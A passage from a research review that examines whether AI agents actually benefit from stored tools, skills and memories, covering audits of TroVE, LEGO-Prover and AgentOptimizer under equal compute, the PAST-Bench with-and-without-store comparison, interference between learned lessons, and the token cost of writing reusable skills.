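Reuse counts for TroVE depend heavily on the counting method. In 2024, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE with CodeLlama-7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Its final libraries contained 15 functions, covering three of the seven subjects. Correct solutions reused a function that tests for prime numbers twice and one that tests for perfect squares once, for a total of three reuses in 3,201 questions.

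The 2026 tables for the same model on the same questions add up to 321 reuses. For TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, the total is nearly 8,800. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted generously this time. They added up three runs and, in each run, counted every correct program among the five that could call the library, so a function can gain up to 15 reuses from one question. The learned functions also differed between runs.

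TroVE therefore reused its functions, at least on tables, but most of them are trivial. A function that computes a total cost accounts for 2,716 of the reuses on TabMWP, and others find a median or add up a column. The three most deeply nested functions in any final library compute a median, count the common divisors of two numbers and find the area of a triangle from its corners. By contrast, some number theory functions have names like `number_of_soldiers_without_group`, which suggests that TroVE stored the solution to one particular problem.

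AgentOptimizer reused its tools much more convincingly. With GPT-4o, the counts add up to 44 reuses in 154 correct geometry answers and 89 in 148 correct precalculus answers. So up to 29% of the correct geometry answers and up to 60% of the correct precalculus answers reused a tool, or somewhat less if some answers called two. AgentOptimizer learned a few tools specific to geometry, such as one that returns the volume and surface area of a cone. But the precalculus tools were mostly generic, and typically called SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to simplify an expression. The baseline agent could already run Python code, so it could do the same without a stored tool.

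Generic tools can raise a reuse count without saving any work. In the date-cleaning jobs, the agent could store a function that runs whatever code it receives. The function would count as reused in all nine later jobs, but the agent would still have to write the date conversion each time.

### Accuracy at equal cost

If LEGO-Prover hardly reused anything, its published gains need another explanation. Accuracy scores can't provide one because, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out, a weak model may fail even with an excellent library, and a strong model may succeed by ignoring a useless library and working from first principles.

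The auditors attribute the library systems' better results to extra computing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success is 47% in six attempts and 77% in 14. A proof checker identifies any correct proof, so further attempts can only help. Real attempts are less independent than this, but a system that gets six times the computing should still beat its rival even if its library doesn't help.

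The LEGO-Prover paper compared its system with Draft-Sketch-Prove, which asks the model for a formal proof directly, and gave both the same number of attempts. Counting attempts leaves out the evolver's work and the extra steps in each of the prover's attempts. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore measured dollars spent for commercial models and tokens used for open ones, and cut LEGO-Prover's attempts until it used roughly as much as the baseline.

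| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | Its cost relative to the baseline | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 5.5× | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 13× | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 30.6% | 16× | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 5.8× | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 6× | 15.7% |

LEGO-Prover does better with four of the five models when the number of attempts is the same, but at equal cost it is clearly ahead only with Llama 3.1.

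This comparison may be unfair to LEGO-Prover, because its library can't grow much in only a few attempts. In the 2025 audit, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had to cut LEGO-Prover from 100 attempts to 17 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 50 to 4 with o3-mini. So they also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, up to roughly LEGO-Prover's full budget. Draft-Sketch-Prove, the baseline, generally did as well or better, again except with Llama 3.1. They couldn't afford to complete this test with o3-mini.

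The gain from TroVE shrank in much the same way. Its developers had reported 20% on MATH, compared with 12% for a baseline in which the model writes programs directly. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave both methods 15 attempts per question in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, and the baseline reached 24%. They suspect that the original baseline had far fewer attempts.

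Sesterhenn and colleagues also corrected a mistake that had lowered TroVE's score. The software took a vote within each of three groups of five programs, then a second vote among the three winners. Suppose two programs in each group give the correct answer and the other three agree on a wrong one, which differs from group to group. The correct answer loses in every group, even though it has six of the 15 votes and no wrong answer has more than three. With a single vote among all 15 programs, TroVE scored 25%. Its lead had shrunk from eight points to one, and they did not find the remaining lead significant.

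Sesterhenn and colleagues also found that at least one of the 15 programs was right for 44% of questions with TroVE and 43% with the baseline. Both methods lost 19 points by choosing a wrong answer from their own attempts, so a better way of choosing could gain far more than the library did.

The 2026 audit allows a further check on whether the library produced TroVE's remaining gains. If it did, the gains should be largest where TroVE reused the most functions. The table shows CodeLlama's accuracy at roughly equal compute alongside its reuse counts. Accuracy is averaged over five runs, and the reuse counts are totals over three.

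| Questions | TroVE | Direct programs | TroVE's lead in points | Reuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precalculus | 20.4% | 15.4% | 5.0 | 0 |
| Counting | 26.9% | 23.6% | 3.3 | 10 |
| Algebra | 29.1% | 26.7% | 2.4 | 0 |
| Number theory | 29.6% | 28.0% | 1.6 | 183 |
| Prealgebra | 32.3% | 32.8% | −0.5 | 128 |
| Intermediate algebra | 12.9% | 13.6% | −0.7 | 0 |
| Geometry | 7.7% | 8.4% | −0.7 | 0 |
| TabMWP | 40.1% | 45.4% | −5.3 | 8,790 |

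TroVE had its largest lead in precalculus, where it never reused a function, and it was furthest behind on TabMWP, where it reused functions thousands of times. This doesn't prove that reuse did harm, since questions about tables differ from precalculus in many ways, but reuse can't explain the leads in precalculus and algebra. Varied prompts might explain them, since TroVE's three kinds of prompt produced an average of 5.5 different answers per question, compared with 4.8 for the baseline. With Llama 3.1, TroVE was behind on nine of ten sets of questions, and its lead on the tenth was within the noise.

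AgentOptimizer reused its tools the most convincingly, but its scores did not improve, even before accounting for cost. With GPT-4o, it scored 64.2% in geometry and 61.7% in precalculus, compared with 66.3% and 63.3% for the same agent without a library. With GPT-4o-mini, it matched that agent in those two subjects and scored lower in three others. The geometry runs cost \$11.22 with the library and \$1.28 without it. Most of the \$11.22 was for training, which an owner could spread over many later problems. But even without the training, each problem usually cost 17% to 40% more, because the model had to read the library's tool descriptions.

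### Why LEGO-Prover stayed ahead with Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 gives the best case for LEGO-Prover. With this model, LEGO-Prover solved 29.0% of the problems, compared with 8.2% for Draft-Sketch-Prove with the same number of attempts. Giving the baseline more attempts closed over half of the gap, but LEGO-Prover stayed ahead. Llama 3.1 was also the only model that reused a lemma verbatim. Judging by accuracy alone, one could reasonably conclude that the library had worked here, even after matching costs.

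Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested this by giving each problem its own store. The evolver could still prove and improve lemmas for a problem, and the prover could still use them there, but no lemma could pass from one problem to another. At the same cost, this version solved 30.9% (±1.3 points) of the problems, compared with 29.0% (±2.1 points) for the full system. Sharing lemmas between problems therefore had no measurable benefit through any kind of reuse, including kinds that a text search would miss.

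The auditors don't know why LEGO-Prover stayed ahead. They guess that Llama 3.1 is better at improving code than at writing it correctly the first time, which would favor a system that keeps returning to its own lemmas for the same problem.

Comparing versions with and without sharing is a stronger test than counting reuse because the only difference is whether lemmas can move between problems. In 2024, the group had run the same comparison with GPT-4o-mini on 12 problems, and the version without sharing solved one fewer problem. They had also removed the five library-using programs from TroVE and replaced them with programs of the other two kinds. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, significantly in two.

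### How far the audits reach

The audits cover GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and Qwen3-14B. The newest date from 2025, and all are far weaker than current models. The results for o3-mini and Qwen3 are rough because they come from a tenth of the LEGO-Prover test set, about 24 problems.

The LEGO-Prover developers' own logs show the same lack of reuse in runs that did work. This matters because the auditors' version may not have worked properly. It scored only 25.8% with GPT-4o-mini, while the developers reported 45.5% to 50% with GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o-mini should be the better model. The auditors' baseline came close to its published score. They tried five rewordings of the prompts and saw no improvement.

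The auditors thank Zhiruo Wang, the TroVE paper's first author, in both the 2024 and 2026 audits for conversations that improved the work, though this doesn't mean that she agrees with their conclusions. According to the 2026 audit, the developers of another system, DynaSaur, also reported low direct reuse of the functions it had learned, along with record results on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. They suggested that learning from tasks in a planned order might help. The auditors point out that DynaSaur and its rivals each got 20 steps, regardless of how much a step cost.

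A low count may also be due to the test problems. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that its questions are too varied for a library to be useful, and that Python's standard libraries already contain most of what the questions have in common. The audits therefore show only that three systems hardly benefited from their libraries on these problems, not that language models can't build useful ones.

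Low reuse can mean that the library is poor or that the tasks gave the agent few chances to reuse anything, so evaluators need to know how much reuse was possible. The 2026 audit proposes building artificial test problems from a known library. For example, if each of 10 functions is needed in 10 problems, a perfect agent would make 90 reuses, and an agent that makes 45 has missed half its chances. With ordinary tasks, someone has to judge in each case whether the agent could have reused a result. *Skill Roulette* (2026), which tests whether coding agents load relevant skills, notes that a record of the run can show whether the agent loaded a skill, but not whether it should have.

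### Higher counts under other definitions

Several studies from 2026 report much more reuse, some of them with newer models, but they count different things. *Skill-Pro* (2026) defines its reuse rate as the share of stored skills used at least once, and also has stricter rates for use on other tasks and by other models. *SkillAny* (2026) reports that an agent with GPT-4.1 called a retrieved skill in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the website, counting steps in failed tasks. In *SkillCraft* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agents called each skill an average of 2.3 to 3 times in easy tasks and 3 to 4.9 times in hard ones. The hard tasks were designed to repeat the same sequences of tool calls more often, which gave agents more opportunities for reuse.

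The highest reuse rate, 91.6%, comes from Embodied-BenchForge (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds tests for robots and other AI systems that act in physical or simulated spaces. It built seven tests, with Qwen3.6-27B coordinating the work and GPT-5.5 Pro producing much of the content. Each test took 40 to 44 of the system's 64 skills, such as generating code or diagnosing a failed check. Using a skill counts as reuse if the system also used that skill for at least one other test, which was true of 263 of the 287 uses.

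The differences between these definitions matter even for a simple library. Suppose an agent stores four functions and then does ten jobs. It uses the date function in all ten jobs and each of the other three in just one.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Functions used in more than one job | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Functions used at least once, as in *Skill-Pro* | 4 of 4, or 100% |
| Average calls per function, as in *SkillCraft* | 3.25 |
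| Uses of functions that another job also used, as in *Embodied-BenchForge* | 10 of 13, or 77% |

The definition explains only a small part of the contrast with LEGO-Prover, however. If each skill's first use doesn't count and all 64 skills were used at least once, Embodied-BenchForge still has 223 reuses out of 287 uses, or 78%. Its rate is high mainly because its skills are the stages of a fixed process. Every test needs a plan, some questions and a way to score the answers, so the system has to use the skills for these stages each time. LEGO-Prover had to predict which lemmas would be useful for problems it hadn't solved yet. Jiang and colleagues' counting rule also doesn't require the system to have written a skill itself, so a high rate is weak evidence that an agent can recognize what is worth keeping.

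The 91.6% also doesn't show how much the reuse helped. Jiang and colleagues removed several components to see how much each contributed. Without checking and repair, for instance, the share of valid questions fell from 93.7% to 62.4%. But these tests show how much it helps to have a component at all. They didn't compare the shared skills with new ones written for each test, which would show how much reusing them helped.

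Skills can be used often and still do harm. *Skill Following* (2026) warns against comparing tasks where an agent fetched a skill with tasks where it didn't, because agents tend to fetch skills on easier tasks. When the same tasks were compared with and without skills, the fetched skills caused more failures than they prevented.

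## Comparing an agent with and without its stored results

Reuse counts show how often an agent used a stored result again, but not whether doing so improved its work. To test that, researchers can run the agent twice on the same series of episodes, once with access to its persistent store and once without it, as a matched control. They keep the model, instructions, tools and grader the same, and attribute any difference in score to the store.

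With a matched control, the agent does the same job with and without its stored results, so the job's difficulty can't account for a difference in scores. Comparing the agent's later jobs with its first is simpler, but an agent that does better on its ninth date-cleaning job than on its first may just have had an easier job.

The comparison can still fail to show that a store is useful. Without its saved function, the agent will probably write a new one and clean the dates correctly anyway. Both runs then pass and the gap in score is zero, even though the store saved work. The gap is most informative when the agent can't recreate the stored result, such as something a user told it weeks ago. For everything else, researchers would also have to compare time and cost.

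### How PAST-Bench is built

Xue and colleagues designed PAST-Bench around the matched control. It has 204 episodes in 26 families (also called scenarios), which test four capabilities. Within a family, the later episodes depend on something that came up earlier.

| Capability | Families | Episodes | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5 | 41 | Apply a fact from an earlier session, such as a user's preference |
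| Procedural reuse | 8 | 64 | Repeat a work procedure with several steps |
| Information gathering | 6 | 48 | Look something up in the store before acting |
| Update | 7 | 51 | Use a corrected fact or rule and drop the old one |

In the information-gathering families, the researchers put the information in the store themselves, so the agent only has to look for it. They also plant a generic default that leads to a plausible wrong answer if the agent doesn't look.

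Each episode has one of four roles. Cold episodes show how the agent handles the work before it could have stored anything. In learning episodes, the agent meets the fact, procedure or correction. Evaluation episodes require the agent to use that information in a new session, without wording that gives it away. Control episodes test other explanations for a gain. Some remove the earlier information, while others add an irrelevant lookalike, an obsolete memory or the wrong skill. Xue and colleagues accept a family's gap as evidence of learning only if it is larger than these other explanations could account for.

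The score for an episode is

$$s = g\,(0.8\,c + 0.2\,e)$$

where $c$ measures how well the agent did the work, $e$ measures how well it recovered from failed tool calls, and $g$ is 0 if it broke a safety rule and 1 otherwise. An agent whose tool calls never fail has an $e$ of 1. It therefore scores 0.2 even if it does none of the work, as long as the session doesn't crash or run out of time. This makes the scores look higher than they are, but the 0.2 cancels out of the gap if it appears in both runs.

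For a family $f$, the gap is

$$\Delta_f = S_f^{\text{with}} - S_f^{\text{without}}$$

where each $S_f$ is the average score on the family's evaluation episodes. Xue and colleagues average the gaps within each capability and then average the four capabilities. A memory family therefore counts for a twentieth of the overall gap, and a procedural family for only a thirty-second.

### One family from start to finish

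The eight episodes in the Fact Correction family involve notes about a software release named Phoenix. In an earlier session, the agent reads in a correction that the release freeze, after which nobody may change the software, has moved from June 14 to June 16, 2026. In a later session, the user asks it to review the day's planning note, list the action items, include the current freeze date and share the note with the people responsible. The note doesn't contain the date, so the agent can only get it from its store.

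Xue and colleagues published a trace of this episode, in which Hermes, the open-source scaffold described earlier, ran MiniMax-M2.7. The agent listed the action items, reported that the note contained no freeze date, and told the user to confirm it with the people responsible. The user had already supplied the date, though a newcomer could reasonably have responded the same way.

Over three runs, Hermes averaged 0.518 on this family with its store and 0.596 without it. So the store didn't help, and may have slightly lowered the score. The agent could get close to 0.6 without the date because it also earned marks for the rest of the job.

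Xue and colleagues then modified Hermes to save the correction as a record with a current and a superseded value, and to show the model only the current value in the next session. In the published trace, this version, Hermes+, gave the right date. It averaged 0.965 on the family with its store and 0.473 without it, a gap of 0.492.

About a quarter of that gap comes from Hermes+ doing worse than Hermes without a store (0.473 against 0.596), rather than from better use of the store. Measured from Hermes's score without a store, the improvement would be 0.369. A gap can grow because the score with the store rises or because the score without it falls, so readers need both scores.

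### Large gains for facts, small gains for procedures

The next table shows the results for seven models, all running in Hermes. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the listed scores because of rounding.

| Model | Overall score, without → with store | Overall gap | Memory gap | Procedural gap | Information gap | Update gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
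| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 → 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 → 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

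Every model did better with its store in all four capabilities, but the gains were uneven. Averaged over the seven models, the gain was 0.30 for memory, 0.26 for update, 0.10 for procedural reuse and 0.08 for information gathering. GLM-5.1 gained 0.20 overall but only 0.09 on procedures. The procedural results are probably the most relevant for anyone who hopes that stored results will help agents with long technical work.

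The small procedural gap doesn't show that the models could manage without the procedures, because their procedural scores were only 0.53 to 0.68 even with the store. The agents may have failed to save or follow the procedure, or the jobs may be hard even for an agent that can see it. A third run with the correct procedure pasted into the prompt could separate these explanations. If an agent scores 0.5 without its store, 0.6 with it and 0.9 with the procedure in the prompt, the store provides a quarter of the possible benefit, and most of the loss comes from failures to save, find or apply the procedure.

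Xue and colleagues conclude that stored experience helps a model most with what it already does well, but the models' scores without the store don't support this. Without it, every model scored highest in information gathering, where adding the store changed scores by no more than 0.11.

Two agents can also gain the same amount from stored results but perform at very different levels. The store raised the memory scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 by about 0.26, but Opus went from 0.32 to 0.58 and MiniMax from 0.50 to 0.77, so a user would prefer MiniMax.

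### Two agents with the same gap

The scaffold also affects the gap. Xue and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.7 in five scaffolds and gave each an evidence score, which measures whether the agent saved, found and applied the result in the expected way.

| Scaffold | Memory gap | Procedural gap | Information gap | Update gap | Overall gap | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes+ | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
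| Hermes | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| nanobot | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| ZeroClaw | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Agent-Zero | −0.27 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Hermes and nanobot had the same overall gap, but Hermes improved in all four capabilities, while most of nanobot's gain came from update tasks. Nanobot's traces also showed no consistent pattern of saving something in one session and reading it in a later one. Its evidence score was 0.57, compared with 0.64 for Hermes.

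The evidence score for a family is the average of five parts:

$$E_f = \tfrac{1}{5}\big(w + a + u + h + (1-p)\big)$$

- $w$ is how closely the saved result matches what the researchers expected, judged by keywords and the number of entries.
- $a$ is how correct the later answers are, counting an answer as zero if the agent didn't consult the expected kind of store.
- $u$ combines whether the agent changed the stored entry with whether its answer was correct.
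- $h$ is the agent's score on more distant evaluation episodes divided by its score on nearer ones, up to a maximum of 1.
- $p$ is the share of saved entries that are irrelevant.

An agent can score 0.4 without using its store, even though Xue and colleagues describe a score of 0 as meaning that the agent did none of what they expected. Because $h$ depends only on task scores, an agent that ignores its store gets full marks for $h$ if it does equally badly on near and distant episodes. It also gets full marks for the last part if it saves nothing irrelevant, and these two parts together are worth 0.4. This may explain how Agent-Zero got 0.39 although its store lowered its task scores.

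The score can also be too strict. An agent that saves a working procedure as a memory record loses marks if the researchers expected a skill. Xue and colleagues say the score shows consistency with an expected route but doesn't prove that the saved result caused the success. They suggest deleting or corrupting one stored item and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. This would be a matched control for a single result, whereas the present control tests the whole store at once.

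The gap therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 when only the model changed and from −0.08 to 0.15 when only the scaffold changed. A developer can't tell from a small gap which of the two to improve. The scaffolds also had different time limits. Agent-Zero had 20 minutes per task and the others had five, because Agent-Zero delegates work to subagents and often ran out of time. An episode that times out scores zero.

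### A larger gap with a lower score

Hermes+ makes five changes to Hermes. It has the agent consult its store before planning. It labels each stored fact with its scope and current value, and saves procedures as skills that the agent can search and revise. It blocks an answer that depends on earlier information until the agent has looked for that information. Finally, it replaces outdated entries at the end of each session.

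Xue and colleagues also tested each change separately. Subtracting each reported gap from the score with the store gives the score without it.

| Version | With store | Without store | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Hermes with only the answer-blocking rule | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Hermes+ | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Ranking these versions by the gap between their scores with and without the store would put the middle one first, even though it has by far the lowest score with the store. The blocking rule lowered the agent's score in both conditions, but more without the store. Perhaps the rule kept making the agent look for information it could not reach. If so, the run without the store isn't a neutral baseline, because the scaffold is still designed to use a store.

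Hermes+ has a slightly larger overall gap than Hermes, but the same score with the store. Over three runs, the gap was 0.13 for Hermes (standard deviation 0.04) and 0.15 for Hermes+ (standard deviation 0.06). Xue and colleagues don't treat the 0.02 difference as a stable gain because it is smaller than the variation between runs. Most differences of a few hundredths in the earlier tables need the same caution, because they didn't publish this variation for the other models and scaffolds.

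The gain on update tasks is more convincing. The gap doubled from 0.12 to 0.24, although its standard deviation also rose, from 0.01 to 0.09. However, the procedural score with the store fell from 0.55 to 0.38. Having two places to store a lesson may have made it harder for the agent to decide where a procedure belonged. In one family, a database job, Hermes+ listed its skills in both learning sessions but created none. When the researchers removed the labeled fact records, it wrote a skill in the first session and opened it in both evaluation sessions.

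Hermes+ processed about 2.5 times as much text per episode as Hermes. Its designers found the faults to fix by reading traces from the same benchmark. They also tried four other models. The overall gap rose by 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed level for GPT-5.4, and fell slightly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Tasks written to need a store

PAST-Bench guarantees that there is something to reuse, so the performance gaps it finds between agents with and without stored results can't show how often real work requires such results. Some of its prompts even forbid the agent from working out a procedure for itself.

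*ARCMEMO* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier comparison on tasks that were not written as a series. It used ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles require inferring a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. The puzzles share basic operations, but none requires the answer to another. Storing general ideas from solved puzzles raised the score from 55.17 to 59.33. The method and scoring differ too much from PAST-Bench's for an exact comparison, but a smaller gain is to be expected when every task can be done from scratch. The method also needed feedback, because it stored ideas only from solutions that had passed a check. In ARC, solutions can be checked against each puzzle's worked examples, but office work often provides no such feedback.

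The jobs in PAST-Bench are also short. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Hermes, took an average of 27 seconds per episode. A gain on such jobs is weak evidence of a gain on tasks that take a person many hours.

Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 generated the whole benchmark, including the episodes, the graders and the lists of results that the agent should store. Three of the researchers then ran and checked the episodes. Both models were also among those tested, so the benchmark might have favored them. GPT-5.4 did have the largest gap, but Opus had an ordinary one.

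A program can check actions such as sharing a note by looking at who received it, but a model, MiniMax-M2.7, scores the open-ended work. Xue and colleagues compared its scores with those of two people on 48 samples, hiding which agent had done the work and whether it had a store. The two people's scores were within 0.25 of each other on 98% of the samples. The model's score was within 0.25 of their average on only 69%, and it was off by more than 0.5 on about one sample in 12.

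Random grading errors matter less when averaged over many episodes, and a grader that overscores both runs equally doesn't affect the gap between them. But a grader that gives higher scores to answers containing specific remembered details, even wrong ones, would favor the run with the store. The check on 48 samples is too small to rule that out.

### Longer chains of web actions

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes a comparison that varies task length. An agent works in simulated web applications on chains of one, three, five or ten steps, where each step depends on the state left by the previous one. In a Gmail chain, for example, the agent has to create a label, rename it and apply it to a particular email. A program checks the application's state after every step, and the chain succeeds only if every step is correct.

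The researchers gave Qwen-32B a playbook, a list of advice from earlier chains. After each batch of five chains, the model marked existing advice as helpful, harmful or neutral and added new advice. The playbook raised the success rate at every chain length. The largest gain was on three-step chains, where the rate rose from 32.4% to 46.5%.

Under the constant failure rate discussed earlier, this gain roughly corresponds to an increase in the agent's horizon, the chain length at which it succeeds half the time, from 1.8 to 2.7 steps, or by almost half. But three-step chains had the largest gain in percentage points, so measuring there favors the playbook. On ten-step chains, success was close to zero with or without it.

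A second test used Qwen-8B, a smaller model that never completed a chain of more than one step before training. The researchers trained it on successful runs by larger Qwen models. It then completed 60.0% of one-step chains, 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. This shows that experience can help with longer chains, but it doesn't show that an agent can reuse its own results, because the experience came from other agents and was trained into the model's weights. The scores also fit poorly with a constant failure rate per step, under which a model that completes 60% of one-step chains should complete only about 22% of three-step chains.

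The playbook may also contain advice drawn from the chains used to test it, because the researchers built it from 25 to 30 chains and set none aside for testing. That would be fair for an agent that repeats the same jobs, but it makes the result weaker evidence about performance on new ones. Within each chain, the agent kept a single conversation going, so particular results, such as the label's new name, were still in its context window. The playbook carried general advice from one chain to the next.

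A larger context window didn't guarantee that a model could complete longer chains. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can take in a million tokens, completed 7% of the three-step Gmail chains, while gpt-oss-120b, which can take in about an eighth as many, completed 40%. Both models are from 2025, but they differ in more than window size.

### A lesson that harms other tasks

PAST-Bench runs each family separately, so it can't detect whether something learned in one family hurts performance in another. Likewise, the date function would pass a test that contained only Leeds jobs, although it gets Chicago's dates wrong.

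Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of interference in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*. Their agent repairs small programs from nine families over 12 rounds. In one family, for instance, the fault concerns whether a range includes its endpoints. After each round, a model proposes a new version of a 360-character lesson that the agent sees with later tasks. A checking program accepts the new version if it improves repairs in the current family and does not clearly worsen them in families from earlier rounds. The researchers then score the agent on hidden tasks from all nine families.

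In each of eight runs that began with the endpoint family, the checker accepted only the first lesson. One such lesson was to count values from low to high inclusive. These lessons raised the endpoint score by 0.398 on average but lowered the scores of four other families by 0.461, 0.234, 0.148 and 0.117. Each figure is an average over only eight hidden tasks. The checker couldn't detect these losses in advance because no other family had appeared yet.

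Cheng and colleagues then kept the same lessons and the same repaired programs and changed only where the lesson applied.

| Where the lesson applied | Average score over all rounds |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.775 |
| To every task | 0.713 |
| To endpoint tasks only | 0.816 |

The same stored lesson therefore made the agent perform worse or better than an agent with no lesson, depending on when the agent saw it. Extra computing can't explain the difference, because another control made all the extra model calls without ever installing a lesson and also scored 0.775.

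Whether such a lesson helps overall depends on how common each kind of task is. Using it everywhere lowered performance in the other eight families by about 0.126 on average. If those eight families are equally common, the gain of 0.398 on endpoint tasks outweighs the losses only when endpoint tasks make up more than about 24% of the work, and they make up 11% of the benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues gave each family its own lesson in 27 further runs with the families in varying orders. The agent averaged 0.848, compared with 0.793 without lessons and 0.785 with one shared lesson. None of the 63 lessons it accepted lowered the next hidden score, while six of the 12 accepted by the agent with a shared lesson did.

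But the test software gave the agent each task's family, which an agent in an office would have to identify itself. When a trained classifier chose the family instead, the average fell to 0.810. Choosing the wrong family can be worse than having no store. On a final set of tasks, the agent scored 0.862 with the right lesson, 0.764 with the initial instructions and 0.686 with a lesson from the wrong family.

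New lessons can also overwrite old ones. In another experiment from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a method called GEPA rewrote a model's instructions as the model moved from tool use to financial questions and then to biology. Accuracy on the financial questions rose by almost 40% during that stage, then fell nearly all the way back after the biology stage. A test that ended before the biology stage would have measured only the gain.

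Cheng and colleagues repeated their 27 runs with GPT-OSS-120B and found no clear difference between any of the methods. This model already scored 0.909 without lessons, so it had little room to improve. It was also poor at writing lessons. Of its 972 attempts, 417 contained no usable lesson, mostly because the model reached its length limit first. With one lesson per family, the agent accepted only two lessons in all 27 runs, so its store held almost nothing that could help or interfere.

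## What reusable skills cost to write and when they pay back

An agent has to spend something on a skill before it can gain anything from it. Suppose a skill costs $a$ to write and lowers the cost of a job from $c$ to $s$. It pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{a}{c-s}$$

jobs. If the agent in the date-cleaning example spends 30,000 tokens writing and testing its function, and each later job then takes 6,000 tokens instead of 10,000, $n$ is 7.5. The agent comes out ahead on the eighth job.

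With only nine later jobs, an agent can make few mistakes before writing the function takes more tokens than reusing it saves. In the earlier calculation, an agent that had saved the function reused it correctly in 81% of later jobs, or 7.3 out of nine on average. At that rate, it would save about 29,000 tokens, slightly less than it spent writing the function.

### Costs that the simple rule leaves out

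A wrong skill can cost more than no skill. Suppose that in a share $w$ of jobs the agent picks the wrong skill, or the skill has a fault, and the agent notices only after spending the 6,000 tokens. It then has to do the job from scratch for another 10,000. The rule becomes

$$n = \frac{a}{(1-w)\,c-s}$$

| Share of uses that go wrong | Jobs needed to pay back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
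| 30% | 30 |
| 40% or more | never |

If the agent doesn't notice the mistake, as with the Leeds function and the Chicago dates, the token count shows a saving even though the dates are wrong. A better measure is therefore total tokens divided by the number of jobs done correctly. By that measure, a skill can be worthwhile even if it increases the tokens used per job. An agent that uses 10,000 tokens per job and gets half of its jobs right uses 20,000 per correct job. If a skill raises these figures to 12,000 tokens and three quarters, the agent uses 16,000 per correct job.

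Some coding skills make agents use more tokens. *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents used 489,000 tokens per case without skills, 593,000 with automatically improved skills and 621,000 with skills written by people. Neither kind of skill saves tokens to offset the work of writing it, so both are worthwhile only if they improve results.

Failed attempts at writing a skill also cost money. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a system in which an expensive model writes skills that a cheap one then runs in physical or simulated spaces. The median successful attempt cost \$6.69, but many attempts produced no usable skill and cost between \$11 and \$120 each. Including those failures, the program cost \$55 per finished skill. If failed attempts likewise made the date function eight times as expensive, it would need 60 jobs to pay back.

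A list of skills, like AgentOptimizer's tool descriptions, adds tokens to every job, even one that uses none of the skills. In one test in *Learning by Doing* (2026), a list of 62 skills added about 2,300 tokens to every model call. The skills still lowered the tokens used per successful episode in all eight comparisons. An agent that searches its library instead of carrying the full list would avoid most of the added tokens.

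### Repetition inside a task: SkillCraft

A reusable skill makes up for the effort of writing it soonest when the work is certain to repeat. *SkillCraft* builds repetition into each of its 126 tasks, which come from 21 families. Each task requires the same work on three to five items, with three to five tool calls per item. For example, the agent may have to analyze the change history of five code repositories. It can save a working sequence of tool calls as a program and run it on the next item. A checker rejects programs that don't run or that return mostly empty fields.

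| Model | Tokens per task without skills | With skills | Change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 million | 0.26 million | −79% | 87% → 90% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.36 million | 0.40 million | −71% | 94% → 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 million | 0.30 million | −54% | 86% → 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.04 million | 0.53 million | −49% | 60% → 69% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.51 million | 0.30 million | −42% | 44% → 44% |
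| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.42 million | 0.38 million | −11% | 93% → 94% |

The agents wrote their skills while doing these tasks, so the token counts should include the tokens used to write the skills. If they do, the skills almost immediately saved as many tokens as writing them used.

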